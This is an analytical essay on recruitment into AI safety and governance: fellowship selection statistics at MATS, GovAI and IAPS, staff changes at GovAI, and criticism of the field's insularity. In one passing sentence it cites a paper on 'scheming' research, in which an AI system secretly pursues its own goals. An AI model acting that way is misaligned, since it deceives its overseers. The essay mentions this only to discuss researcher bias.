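The sample therefore consisted of activities and the material they produced, not a representative set of people, and the study was not designed to measure the age, gender or academic training of people in the field. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know how the community forms and sustains itself. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

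One critique begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. This route resembles O'Keefe's, but Brundage and Dafoe entered the field in other ways, and an invented example is not evidence of how common the route is.

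The forums can influence who stays as well as who joins. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution by hand, and readers then vote posts up or down. Transformer reports that membership of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and that a job in alignment is not enough to earn it. These rules keep out careless writing, but they also favour newcomers who already know which arguments and terms regular members respect. Prize competitions are open to more people, but organisers still choose the question and judge the answers.

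Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers, so readers cannot tell whether the AI safety community is unusually closed or recruits much as other young fields do. Economists and climate scientists also have conferences, prizes and professors who help favoured students find jobs. Readers can learn more from the study about how members could come to think alike than about how alike they are.

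Their larger claim is that members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations give the community lasting influence over public debate. These moves are easy to document, but how much they changed is a matter of judgement. Ahmed judged that the community had been "extraordinarily effective" in the media and in policy. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue with Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships to draw scientists and policy specialists into "a very specific ideology". Metcalf gave no source for the figure in the interview. It is more than three times the sum that Politico reported for Horizon's first group, though it may cover several programmes. Levine had declined to say how much Open Philanthropy had spent since then.

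Ahmed was also concerned about disclosure. When a philosopher asked whether the community had rules like those for tobacco-funded research, Ahmed said the opposite was true, because some forum posts advised people to play down a project's link to effective altruism. Ahmed did not say how common this advice was. Outsiders who do not know about such links may count several connected organisations as independent.

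The special issue had some of the insularity that its contributors criticised. Burrell said she had collected papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and that the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf called the process "supportive" and said earlier reviewers had complained of negativity and overgeneralising about the community. Some of those reviewers may have been defending their own field, but authors who share a critical view of AI companies are also less likely to notice when a colleague overstates the case against those companies.

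Some people who work on AI safety have taken the criticism seriously. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study's findings about reliance on trust and reputation to argue for a code of conduct. The code would require researchers to share their materials and let others verify their claims, so that outsiders could challenge them even if the community stayed close-knit. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* discusses how newcomers first hear the arguments. Its author worries that people may accept the conclusions of a case for AI risk that confused them, and that bad arguments will put off the more careful recruits.

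### Transformer on insularity

By late 2025 similar criticism was appearing in Transformer, a publication with close ties to the field. Its article on AI safety's insularity criticised a community funded largely by Coefficient Giving, which the outlet disclosed is also its own main funder. The funding evidently did not prevent criticism, but it means that Transformer was not an outsider in the way that Politico was, and that its reporter had easier access to people in the field.

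Those people gave the most direct evidence about hiring in any of the four works. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew, because a stranger had to be checked from scratch. The article also describes METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired other staff from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder with ties to effective altruism. Two organisations are too few to show a general pattern, and both do technical work, but Altair's reason would apply to any small employer, including a governance institute.

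The article attributes some of the insularity to the universities. David Krueger, a professor at Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. On this account, academics' reluctance led newcomers to enter through the community's own forums and training programmes, which helped make the field homogeneous.

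Ford, the article's author, infers that friendship and shared funding lead to groupthink. Part of the evidence is a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language experiments of the 1970s, whose researchers saw more in the animals' signs than was there. The paper warns that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into their results. This danger is plausible, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Ford also reports that interviewees said researchers generally handled conflicts of interest in good faith.

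Field members mostly defended their habits on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". The strength of this argument depends on when advanced AI will arrive. A three-month wait uses up an eighth of the remaining time if AI is two years away, but little more than 1 per cent if it is 20 years away, and a researcher who expects the longer wait might well find an outside reviewer worth the delay. The defence will persuade outsiders least, since they often doubt the short forecasts.

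Other reasons had less to do with urgency. Krueger had asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, and they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

These habits are likely to hurt governance researchers more than technical ones. An alignment team can test a method on a model without persuading anyone else, but a proposed law needs support from officials who have never read the forums. One reader of Transformer wrote that researchers who mostly addressed one another had not learned to explain their work to anyone else. The reader added that they relied on abstract calculations about billions of future lives, while climate scientists had at least made their findings understandable.

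## Entry programmes and how they select, 2019 to 2026

In 2018 Dafoe told newcomers that getting started partly meant emailing someone. Thousands now apply for fellowships, which are paid placements that usually last about three months. GovAI's first fellowship, in 2019, had at least 50 applicants for each of its five places. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with offices in Washington and London, chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants, or one in 193, according to its year-end review (IAPS, 2025). It expects to take up to 45 fellows for spring 2027.

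Getting in has not become harder everywhere. MATS, a mainly technical programme, made offers to 5.7 per cent of its applicants for summer 2026 (126 of 2,203), compared with at most 2 per cent for GovAI's first fellowship seven years earlier. Low acceptance rates can exaggerate the competition, because one person may apply to several programmes and the first form is short. In its call for autumn applicants, MATS (2026) estimated that the form takes one to two hours.

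### Selection at GovAI and IAPS

GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* describes four selection steps. Candidates send a written submission, and those GovAI selects complete an automated assessment of about 20 minutes. Some then do a paid, remote work test, and GovAI interviews the finalists by video or phone. In 2025, candidates went straight from the written submission to the work test.

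A reader of Flynn's 2017 post had asked for a test like this. The test gives managers direct evidence about candidates nobody at the institute knows. GovAI judges candidates on the quality of their work, relevant expertise, judgement and "team fit". Team fit includes a serious interest in a career in AI governance, a much looser test of commitment than belief in longtermism.

In 2025 GovAI listed history, sociology, philosophy and law among the disciplines it wanted. Its 2026 research call omits all four and adds biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies and risk management, though GovAI also welcomes other backgrounds. The omission of law is surprising because so much of GovAI's early legal work had depended on O'Keefe. In the new call, GovAI also no longer gives special encouragement to women, gender minorities and people of colour, and instead welcomes "applicants from a wide range of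 backgrounds".

A second route, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, is for people who want jobs in areas such as communications, operations or policy engagement. It uses the same four steps. Both tracks pay £12,000 for three months and normally require full-time work in London. GovAI can sponsor visas and sometimes makes exceptions for senior candidates. A mid-career official with a family may still find the move harder than a recent graduate would. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* announced a Washington edition for early- and mid-career professionals.

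IAPS favours government experience more explicitly. According to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, applicants need no technical expertise or policy experience, but work in government, particularly in the United States, is a strong advantage. After the first application, candidates complete a written task, a short recorded interview and a live interview. Fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000, and they can work remotely after two weeks in Washington.

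The biographies in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* suggest that the fellowship attracts people whom the founding institutes rarely employed. At least 12 of the 28 fellows had worked for a government, a legislature or the armed forces. Yvette Bourcicot had been a senior US Army official and had represented the United States in weapons negotiations at the United Nations. Calvin Duff had spent ten years in the British Foreign Office and trained in Cantonese. Three fellows were academic philosophers or doctoral students in philosophy, and three had or were studying for law degrees. Several other fellows were undergraduates.

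At least five of the 28 had already held a fellowship in AI safety, law or governance. Duff had just finished one at GovAI, and two others had been at MATS. Without similar details for the thousands of people IAPS turned down, it is impossible to tell whether its selectors preferred officials or simply had many good ones to choose from.

### MATS's central review

A set of 31 analyses of MATS's application records provides much more information about its selection. The overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 and was meant to help plan the autumn round. It is unsigned, but the author probably worked with MATS's staff, because one analysis describes a labelling step as "Sanyu-side" and MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar* names Rajakumar as the program manager who runs the application process. A note about a bug "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI agent did part of the work.

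The tables are more reliable than the written conclusions, which sometimes contradict them. For example, MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that the share of applicants whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree has grown, but its table shows a fall from 44 to 35 per cent. However, the table's education categories for 2026 add up to only 75 per cent, so the apparent fall in applicants with doctorates, from 28 to 8 per cent, may be a recording error.

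MATS divides its mentors into "streams", each with its own research topic. These once reviewed their own applicants. For its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, MATS introduced a central and partly blinded review, in which reviewers do not see everything about a candidate. It had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991 of 2,203.
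2. A language model graded the rest against set criteria, and 804 went forward.
3. Applicants chose particular streams, and the mentors reviewed and ranked them. Mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

In its main technical track, MATS based half of the second-stage score on research skills, 35 per cent on technical ability and 15 per cent on soft skills. It then reduced the research score for applicants whose experience was less relevant to the streams they wanted. An applicant with full marks for research kept all 50 points if their experience matched directly, 42.5 if it was in an adjacent field and 30 if it was in a distant one. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it makes entry harder for able people from other fields.

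The scores also predict poorly how fellows will do. Results on a coding test that MATS used for earlier cohorts helped predict who got in, but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings. All the information in an application together explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Still, with predictions this weak, a programme could probably take more unusual candidates from near the cut-off without much risk to quality.

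### Women and men in the MATS figures

MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* counts the men and women who passed the "mentors' bar" in four cohorts. The figures for the seventh and eighth cohorts use an approximation of who passed.

| Cohort | Women's share of applicants | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | 31 of 377 (8.2%) |
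| 8 | 27% | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | 42 of 597 (7.0%) |
| 9 | 29% | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | 45 of 484 (9.3%) |
| 10 | 31% | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | 76 of 918 (8.3%) |
| All four | 29% | 77 of 989 (7.8%) | 194 of 2,376 (8.2%) |

Women did better than men in two cohorts and worse in the other two. The overall difference is 0.4 percentage points, and chance could easily produce a difference of two points in either direction. Only the tenth cohort had the new central review, so it is too early to say whether partial blinding helped anyone. The numbers for most ethnic groups are too small to support any conclusion.

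The gender table omits about 41 per cent of the completed applications to these cohorts. The pooled figures also count some people more than once. In 2026, 569 applicants said they had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. The rise in women's share looks smaller when measured from the earlier summer 2024 cohort, for which women were already about 28 per cent of applicants.

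Equal pass rates would not show that women had equal access to the programme. Suppose 1,000 men and 400 women apply, and 80 men and 32 women pass, which is 8 per cent of each group. If another 600 equally able women never heard of the programme, it has missed 48 women who would have passed, but the pass rates are still equal. Equal rates can also conceal unfair treatment, because if women apply only when they are unusually well qualified, fair reviewers should pass a larger share of women than of men.

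The figures are even weaker evidence about women in governance, because most applicants were technical. In 2026, 76 per cent chose the main technical track, Empirical, while 27 per cent chose at least one of the two governance tracks. The gender table does not separate the tracks, and women who applied for policy work could have done much better or worse than men without changing the totals much.

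### Results for the policy tracks

The counts in the next table come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Policy & Strategy is the track closest to the founding cohort's work. Technical Governance applies technical methods to governance problems.

| Track | Applied | Reached mentors' review | Ranked by mentors | Offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
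| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7 |

People who chose several tracks are counted in each, so the rows overlap. Someone who chose both Policy & Strategy and Empirical, and then joined a technical stream, would count among the 17 offers in the first row. Fewer than 17 fellows therefore probably went into policy research.

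MATS scored policy applicants on analytical communication instead of technical ability, and adjusted the research part of the score for relevance to both policy and technical work. MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* compares the scores with the mentors' choices. When one Policy & Strategy applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they did not are randomly chosen, the ranked applicant has the higher score about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a low score could stop an application from reaching the mentors.

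A writing test did much worse. For the 82 governance applicants who completed it, the equivalent figure was 53 per cent, with a margin of error from 38 to 69 per cent. The sample is too small to justify dismissing such tests, but the result is a reason for GovAI to check how well its own work test predicts performance.

Mentors ranked none of the 91 applicants in the policy review who had low marks for research skills. That may be right for a research fellowship, but a regulator with 15 years' experience can know a great deal about how rules work without having published any research, and the founding cohort lacked that knowledge. MATS's autumn call encourages policy professionals who know how government operates to apply, so it needs a way of scoring applications that identifies them.

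### Referees and views about risk

Applicants who know people in the field are still more likely to succeed. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2 per cent of the others. This gap overstates the advantage, because applicants who dropped out early often had no references on record. Even so, among technical applicants who reached the last stage, this type of reference predicted who would be ranked better than any other type.

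The advantage could come from skill, since people who have worked at a safety organisation have practised the research. It could also come from trust because, as Altair told Transformer, a familiar candidate needs less checking. The two are hard to separate. The analysis recommends showing reviewers more prominently which applicants have a referee at an AI safety organisation, which would save reviewers time but also increase the advantage of people already in the network. Being in the network is not currently a requirement, as 140 of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked had no such referee.

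Having a referee in government or at a policy organisation seems to have helped applicants slightly. Mentors ranked 12.2 per cent of applicants with one and 8.3 per cent of those without. The written conclusions wrongly describe having such a referee as a disadvantage.

MATS also asked applicants to put AI risks in order, and scored how closely their answers matched its own. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of applicants in the top fifth for agreement and 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. Most of the difference arose before mentors saw the applications. Low scorers may have known less about the subject or been weaker in other ways, so disagreement with MATS was not necessarily the reason they were ranked less often.

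The analysis recommends keeping the question as "a cheap and effective screen". It is cheap, but it does not distinguish careful applicants with unusual views from those who have barely thought about the subject, because both lose points. A programme that wants new ideas would learn more by asking applicants to defend their ranking and marking their arguments.

*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026) shows that an outsider can get in. The applicant had studied mathematics and computer science, had no AI safety work on their CV and did badly on a coding test, but won a place in a stream run by OpenAI's safety team. The other eight streams they applied to rejected them. The process took 35 to 40 hours, including 20 to 25 hours on essays due in about a week. The applicant did this during a software internship, but a parent with a full-time job might not manage it.

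### Where fellows go next

Fellowships could draw a wider range of people into the field or pass the same people from one programme to the next. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* provides the best evidence on this, based on the profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni of nine programmes. The programmes include ERA, a research fellowship, and Talos, which focuses on placing people in European AI policy.

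| Programme | People in the dataset | Did another fellowship | Before this one | After this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of participants went on to another fellowship, since all nine programmes are supposed to lead to jobs. A commenter replied that changing careers may take some people six months instead of three. ERA seems to work partly as a feeder, since twice as many of its fellows go on to another programme as come from one.

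Nearly four in five people had done only one fellowship, which suggests that the programmes mostly bring in people who are new to fellowships. They might not be new to the wider community, however, since someone who had run an effective altruism group for three years would still count as a newcomer in this dataset.

The governance programmes appear closely connected. Clay found 13 links between GovAI and ERA, as many as between MATS and SPAR, a technical programme, although GovAI and ERA are much smaller than MATS. Clay also found nine links between GovAI and IAPS and seven between GovAI and Talos. These counts do not fit the table well, because only four of the 12 IAPS fellows had done any other fellowship, so at most four could have been GovAI fellows. Clay may have counted some links twice or included people who worked at IAPS in another role.

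The data come from LinkedIn, so they miss anyone who did not list a fellowship there. Clay suspects that people often leave out less prestigious programmes, which would mean that more people did several fellowships than the table shows. A rough estimate that 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety is less reliable, because Clay produced it quickly, with AI tools and no formal definition of such work. The dataset also cannot show how many alumni would have entered the field without a fellowship.

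### Programmes for under-represented groups

Some programmes recruit from groups or places that the larger ones reach less well, as Athena does for women. In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month research fellowship on how AI systems and people can cooperate. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the fellowship accepted about 1% of applicants. It took ten fellows, which would mean roughly 1,000 people applied.

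Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) runs a remote, part-time fellowship for Black researchers, students and professionals, with streams in alignment, governance and security. Two of its three founders had managed research at MATS. In its first funding appeal, BASE reported more than 400 expressions of interest and over 50 offers from potential mentors. It planned four weeks of training followed by eight weeks of research with a mentor.

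BASE argues that safety teams with similar backgrounds are likely to make the same mistakes, and that Black researchers would make different ones. Whether this is true depends, as with the Hong and Page theorem, on what knowledge and methods the recruits bring. BASE has a stronger argument about access. It says many of the people it has found are outside effective altruism and AI safety networks, and that the usual funders are unlikely to pick them. It also argues that a global treaty on AI would need experts from regions such as Africa and Latin America.

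The appeal sought $350,950, mostly for staff and fellows' stipends. A later one, BASE's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, put the total raised over 12 months at about $15,000, less than IAPS pays a single fellow. Two-thirds of it came from Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and advises BASE. BASE still trained 20 fellows in its first cohort, and Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026) advertised a second. BASE aimed for at least 60 per cent of fellows to go on to a job, internship or further fellowship in the field. The later appeal reports how many people BASE trained, but not how many went on to such positions.

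## Whom employers have hired since 2022

Whether a newcomer stays in AI governance after a fellowship depends on what employers want. GovAI is a good employer to follow because it has regularly described its staff since it was part of FHI. It had five full-time researchers in 2018 and seven in 2019. In November 2026, its *Team* page listed 60 people.

### GovAI's staff in 2026

The table sorts the 60 by job title.

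| Kind of post | People |
|---|---|
| Research, longer-term posts | 10 |
| Research, visiting posts | 17 |
| Managing and editing research | 6 |
| Policy adviser and general counsel | 2 |
| Hiring and personnel | 8 |
| Fellowships, community and communications | 5 |
| Operations and executive support | 10 |
| Executive director and chief of staff | 2 |
| **Total** | **60** |

GovAI's early counts covered only researchers, so the seven counted in 2019 should be compared with the 27 researchers in 2026, ten of whom hold longer-term posts. The rest of the staff has probably grown faster. In 2019, GovAI invited people who wanted to work there to contact Markus Anderljung. By 2026, it had eight people working in hiring and personnel, more than were on its core research team in 2019.

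Most of this growth is recent. GovAI had 25 staff in May 2024. It had about 30 full-time staff at the start of 2025 and 40 at the end (GovAI, 2026). Its spending rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025. In 2024 it became independent of Effective Ventures, the effective altruism charity that had been its legal home. Its main backers changed less. The three institutional funders it thanked for 2025 were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, all of which have long supported work on catastrophic risk.

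Sandberg blamed Oxford's appointment rules for narrowing FHI's staff. GovAI left the university in 2021, so its staff since then partly tests that claim. In May 2024, GovAI published biographies of its 17 researchers. Three had their highest stated degree or professorship in law, three in politics or public affairs, two in economics, two in computing, two in philosophy and one in psychology. Another had a joint degree in politics and philosophy, and three biographies gave no subject. None of the prominent researchers of 2018 to 2021 whose degrees are known had a highest degree in economics or computing. The range of subjects therefore seems to have widened, as Sandberg's account would predict, although GovAI also had far more money by then. GovAI has not published figures on gender or ethnicity, so it is unclear whether leaving Oxford changed those too.

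### Officials in visiting posts

Few people in the founding cohort had run anything in government. Rebecca Hersman, a senior research scholar at GovAI, directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency until January 2025. She oversaw more than 2,200 people in over 50 countries and a budget of more than $2.4 billion for countering weapons of mass destruction (GovAI's *Rebecca Hersman*; the Department of War's *Rebecca Hersman*). From 2009 to 2015 she was a deputy assistant secretary of defense. Zachary Bernstein, a research scholar, spent 20 years in American national security and intelligence, including at the White House and the State Department (GovAI's *Zachary Bernstein*).

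GovAI has also hired people from other professions to support its researchers. Its senior research editor, Elias Groll, was a journalist and editor for more than a decade and led cybersecurity coverage at the news site CyberScoop, according to GovAI's *Elias Groll*.

However, Hersman and Bernstein both hold one-year visiting positions, and Hersman also works as a consultant and for two other research organisations. The visiting scholars in May 2024 included a former US diplomat, a former adviser to British Treasury ministers, a lawyer who had worked for the German government and a former clerk at the Supreme Court of Canada. None of these four was on the staff page in November 2026. GovAI designed the posts to be short, so the departures don't indicate failure, but it has to keep replacing the knowledge each scholar takes with them. In 2019 and 2020, GovAI added policy experience mainly through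 affiliates who had jobs elsewhere. A visiting scholar is far more available than an affiliate, but still has little time to build a team or change the research agenda.

During 2025 GovAI offered more permanent posts to three former scholars, Sophie Williams, John Halstead and Matthew van der Merwe. Halstead has a doctorate in political philosophy and had worked at Founders Pledge, a charity with roots in effective altruism. Van der Merwe has a master's degree in philosophy and came from FHI (GovAI's *Matthew van der Merwe*). Halstead had also worked for a television company, and van der Merwe as an analyst of cement companies. These two had backgrounds similar to those of people at the Oxford institute in 2018, though three hires are too few to establish a pattern.

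### What the job advertisements ask for

The table compares some job advertisements from the end of the founding period with more recent ones. The advertisements are evidence of what employers wanted, though not of whom they hired.

| Post | Degree | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, Senior Research Scholar, 2019 | Master's in a "technical field" | Some contribution to publications or presentations |
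| GovAI, Researcher, 2020 | First degree | Evidence of research potential |
| GovAI, Research Fellow, 2020 | Bachelor's or master's; typically a doctorate or equivalent experience | At least two years of research |
| GovAI, Senior Research Fellow, 2020 | Doctorate | Typically five years or more after the doctorate |
| GovAI, Research Fellow, 2025 | No strict requirement | Typically several years of research or policy work |
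| GovAI, DC Chief of Staff, 2026 | None stated | A record of working effectively in Washington |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, postdoctoral researcher, 2026 | Doctorate or equivalent | Expertise in AI governance and engagement with policy |

Effective altruism hardly appears as a hiring criterion. In an undated advertisement for a research project manager, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that experience with the movement "may be an advantage" but was not essential. The vacancy number suggests that the advertisement predates 2019. The institute's *Senior Research Scholar* notice does not mention such experience, although it lists the Centre for Effective Altruism first among the institute's close partners. GovAI did not mention the movement in its advertisements of 2020, 2025 or 2026.

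That does not rule out the informal preference the critics alleged. In 2025 GovAI still required research fellows to give "a compelling explanation" of how the role would help them have a large impact. Someone who has followed 80,000 Hours' advice will have practised that answer, while a regulator who simply finds AI policy interesting may not know what GovAI is looking for.

GovAI's list of suitable subjects always included law. The Future of Humanity Institute's examples of a "technical field" included economics, political science and analytic philosophy but not law. But when the institute advertised GovAI posts later in 2019, it named law, history and sociology among the relevant disciplines and said it was interested in people with policy-making experience. GovAI used the same wording in 2020.

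The application process probably discouraged some of those people. In 2019, second-stage candidates had to supply two academic references and a paper they had written, preferably alone. A year later, the Future of Humanity Institute again asked GovAI's applicants for two academic referees. A trade official with 15 years' experience might have neither an academic referee nor a paper she was allowed to publish. GovAI's *Research Fellow* notice for the 2025 post lists a written application, a paid work test, two interviews and reference checks, and does not require academic referees.

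These documents also show that some of the change came before 2022. Professionalisation, the move from recruiting through acquaintances to open competition and specialist roles, had begun at FHI by 2019, when candidates took a timed test and had two interviews. The later hiring process depends less on academic credentials and more on evidence of expertise.

Pay changed more. FHI's 2019 post paid between £32,236 and £36,609. GovAI's research fellows in London now typically receive £80,000 to £100,000, though they need more experience. The University of Oxford's 2026 advertisement for a *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk* lists a salary of £39,424 to £58,265. Independence from the university has therefore made it easier for GovAI to compete for mid-career lawyers and officials. The Oxford Martin initiative, which one GovAI researcher directs, looks for doctorates in subjects such as political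 science, computer science, engineering, law or policy, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Postdoctoral Researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*.

### The skills in short supply

In 2017, when a reader asked which discipline came closest to the work Flynn most wanted done, the answer was analytic philosophy. In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at that year's Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for those who run effective altruism's central organisations. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy came top with an average of 6.8, and philosophical training came last with 3.0. Government and policy expertise was also near the top, and respondents disagreed less about it than about most other skills.

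Although their job was to build the effective altruism movement, the respondents also strongly agreed that AI safety work should include many more people from outside the movement. This statement had the most support of any about AI safety in the survey. *Doing EA Better* had demanded something similar the year before.

The ratings are only rough evidence about AI governance. The questions covered the whole movement, which also works on global health and animal welfare, and the organisers had invited many attendees for their knowledge of branding and funding. A parallel survey of other organisations received seven replies.

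Respondents also estimated how much money would compensate their organisation for leaving a typical post empty. The average was $272,222 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. Many found such questions hard, so the amounts are unreliable, but the ratio of about five to one fits other evidence that senior people were scarcer.

Brundage (2024), then at OpenAI, had the same impression of AI policy research. He wrote that there were too few senior researchers who could work independently and mentor others, and a great many junior applicants for each job. He stressed that this was anecdotal, and that he meant a surplus relative to the jobs available, not to what the world needed. He attributed this to the field being young and people taking years to gain experience. New think tanks and start-ups were competing for the few experienced people, so many advertised jobs were fairly senior.

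In 2017 he had advised newcomers to get to know the right people and ask about unadvertised jobs. He now called that advice "basically obsolete" and told them to "just apply", and not to take the listed requirements too literally, since their competitors wouldn't. He thought people from under-represented backgrounds were especially likely to underestimate which jobs they could get. He did not look for a single profile, and his team included people trained in political science, law, computer science, economics and philosophy. A portfolio of writing counted for more than any degree. He suggested that people who could not yet find a policy job work in engineering or product management while publishing on AI policy.

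Other employers describe more specific needs. GovAI reports growing demand for non-researchers, such as managers, communications staff and specialists in dealing with policymakers. Helen Toner, who leads the Washington think tank CSET, wrote in its 2025 annual report that CSET had wanted data skills, foreign languages and national security experience "from the beginning". If so, CSET was recruiting while the founding cohort was still at work for some of the knowledge that critics found missing elsewhere, and the changes at GovAI partly bring it into line with CSET.

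The market for lawyers has also grown. The Institute for Law and AI, successor to the Legal Priorities Project, expanded its core team from 20 to 28 during 2025 (LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*). In 2022 its predecessor hoped to find one senior researcher with a background in US law. By 2025 the institute had separate teams for US law, European law and longer-term legal questions, and its director, Christoph Winter, was advising the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

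### Governments as employers

Governments were barely hiring for this work when Flynn told people to prepare for it, but they now compete with research institutes for staff. Jade Leung, an early GovAI researcher, is chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and advises the prime minister on AI. Recent GovAI fellows have also joined the AI Security Institute. Brundage thought government recruitment might create junior jobs but would not ease the shortage of senior people, because some people suited to senior government posts were already supervising others elsewhere.

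Some people move between the field and government. GovAI lends staff to the British technology ministry and to the OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on policy. Anderljung spent time in the UK Cabinet Office and later served as a vice-chair of the group drafting the EU's code of practice, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*. These moves partly answer the old complaint that nobody in the field knew how officials work. Anderljung learned this after joining the field, as the medical commenter on Flynn's post had recommended, though in a more senior position than the commenter had in mind.

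In the United States, people on different sides of AI policy debates agree that the government struggles to recruit. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), a brief from a conservative think tank, blames slow hiring, uncompetitive pay, low prestige and an excessive emphasis on diversity policies. It proposes higher salaries for technical staff and a reserve of specialists who could keep their private careers. IAPS has also studied the shortage of AI security staff across federal agencies and proposed a way to bring in extra people during an emergency. The shortage also sustains demand for fellows whose salaries someone else pays, the arrangement that has drawn the most political criticism.

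### Conservative criticism

The critics in Politico's 2023 coverage worried mainly about corporate influence and the neglect of present harms. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, objections came increasingly from the right. In the second half of that year, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered the Horizon fellowship again and emphasised the fellowship's work on limiting exports of advanced chips to China.

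Horizon's website mentioned export controls in its profiles of two fellows, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the agency that administers the controls. Both later received offers to stay in government. A third fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who introduced a bill that would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

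The article shows that fellows worked on a subject many effective altruists care about, and that a temporary placement can turn into a lasting job. Its evidence that fellows influenced the bill is weaker. The newspaper points out that national security hawks also favour export controls, so Banks may well have wanted the bill whoever was on his staff.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that the host office directs each fellow's work, and that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum". By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices and six with Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken Horizon fellows. These placements make it hard to describe the programme as a service for Democrats, but they don't show the fellows' own politics, since a Republican senator can hire a Democrat for their expertise in semiconductors.

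*The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, is broader and much harsher. It links people who fund effective altruism with Anthropic's founders and investors, and calculates that 99.8 per cent of their combined political giving, more than $611 million, went to Democrats. It accuses fellowships funded by Coefficient Giving of having "embedded" sympathetic staff in Senate offices and several federal departments. It also connects this network with Anthropic's open conflict with the Trump administration, so a link to effective altruism had become a liability for anyone seeking work in a Republican office.

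Even if the sums are right, they describe donors, and the report's summary gives no figures on the politics of the fellows those donors funded. The EA Survey is stronger evidence for the group's suspicion, since it has found far more people in the movement on the left than on the right. A fellowship that recruited from the movement without trying to correct for this imbalance would attract few conservatives.

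GovAI now presents its Washington programmes as bipartisan. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* calls the fellowship "bipartisan" and says it is "committed to intellectual diversity and bipartisanship". GovAI uses the same words for a free evening course on AI policy that it opened in 2026 to congressional staff, federal officials and think-tank researchers. Its new chief of staff in Washington must be able to work with people "across the political spectrum" and help GovAI to be seen as an honest broker (GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff*).

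GovAI has not said that it was answering its critics. It was already seeking "a broad set of political perspectives" in its first Washington notice, from early 2025, months before the Examiner's article. The change of administration is enough to explain this, because a think tank that wants to advise the government needs people the government will listen to.

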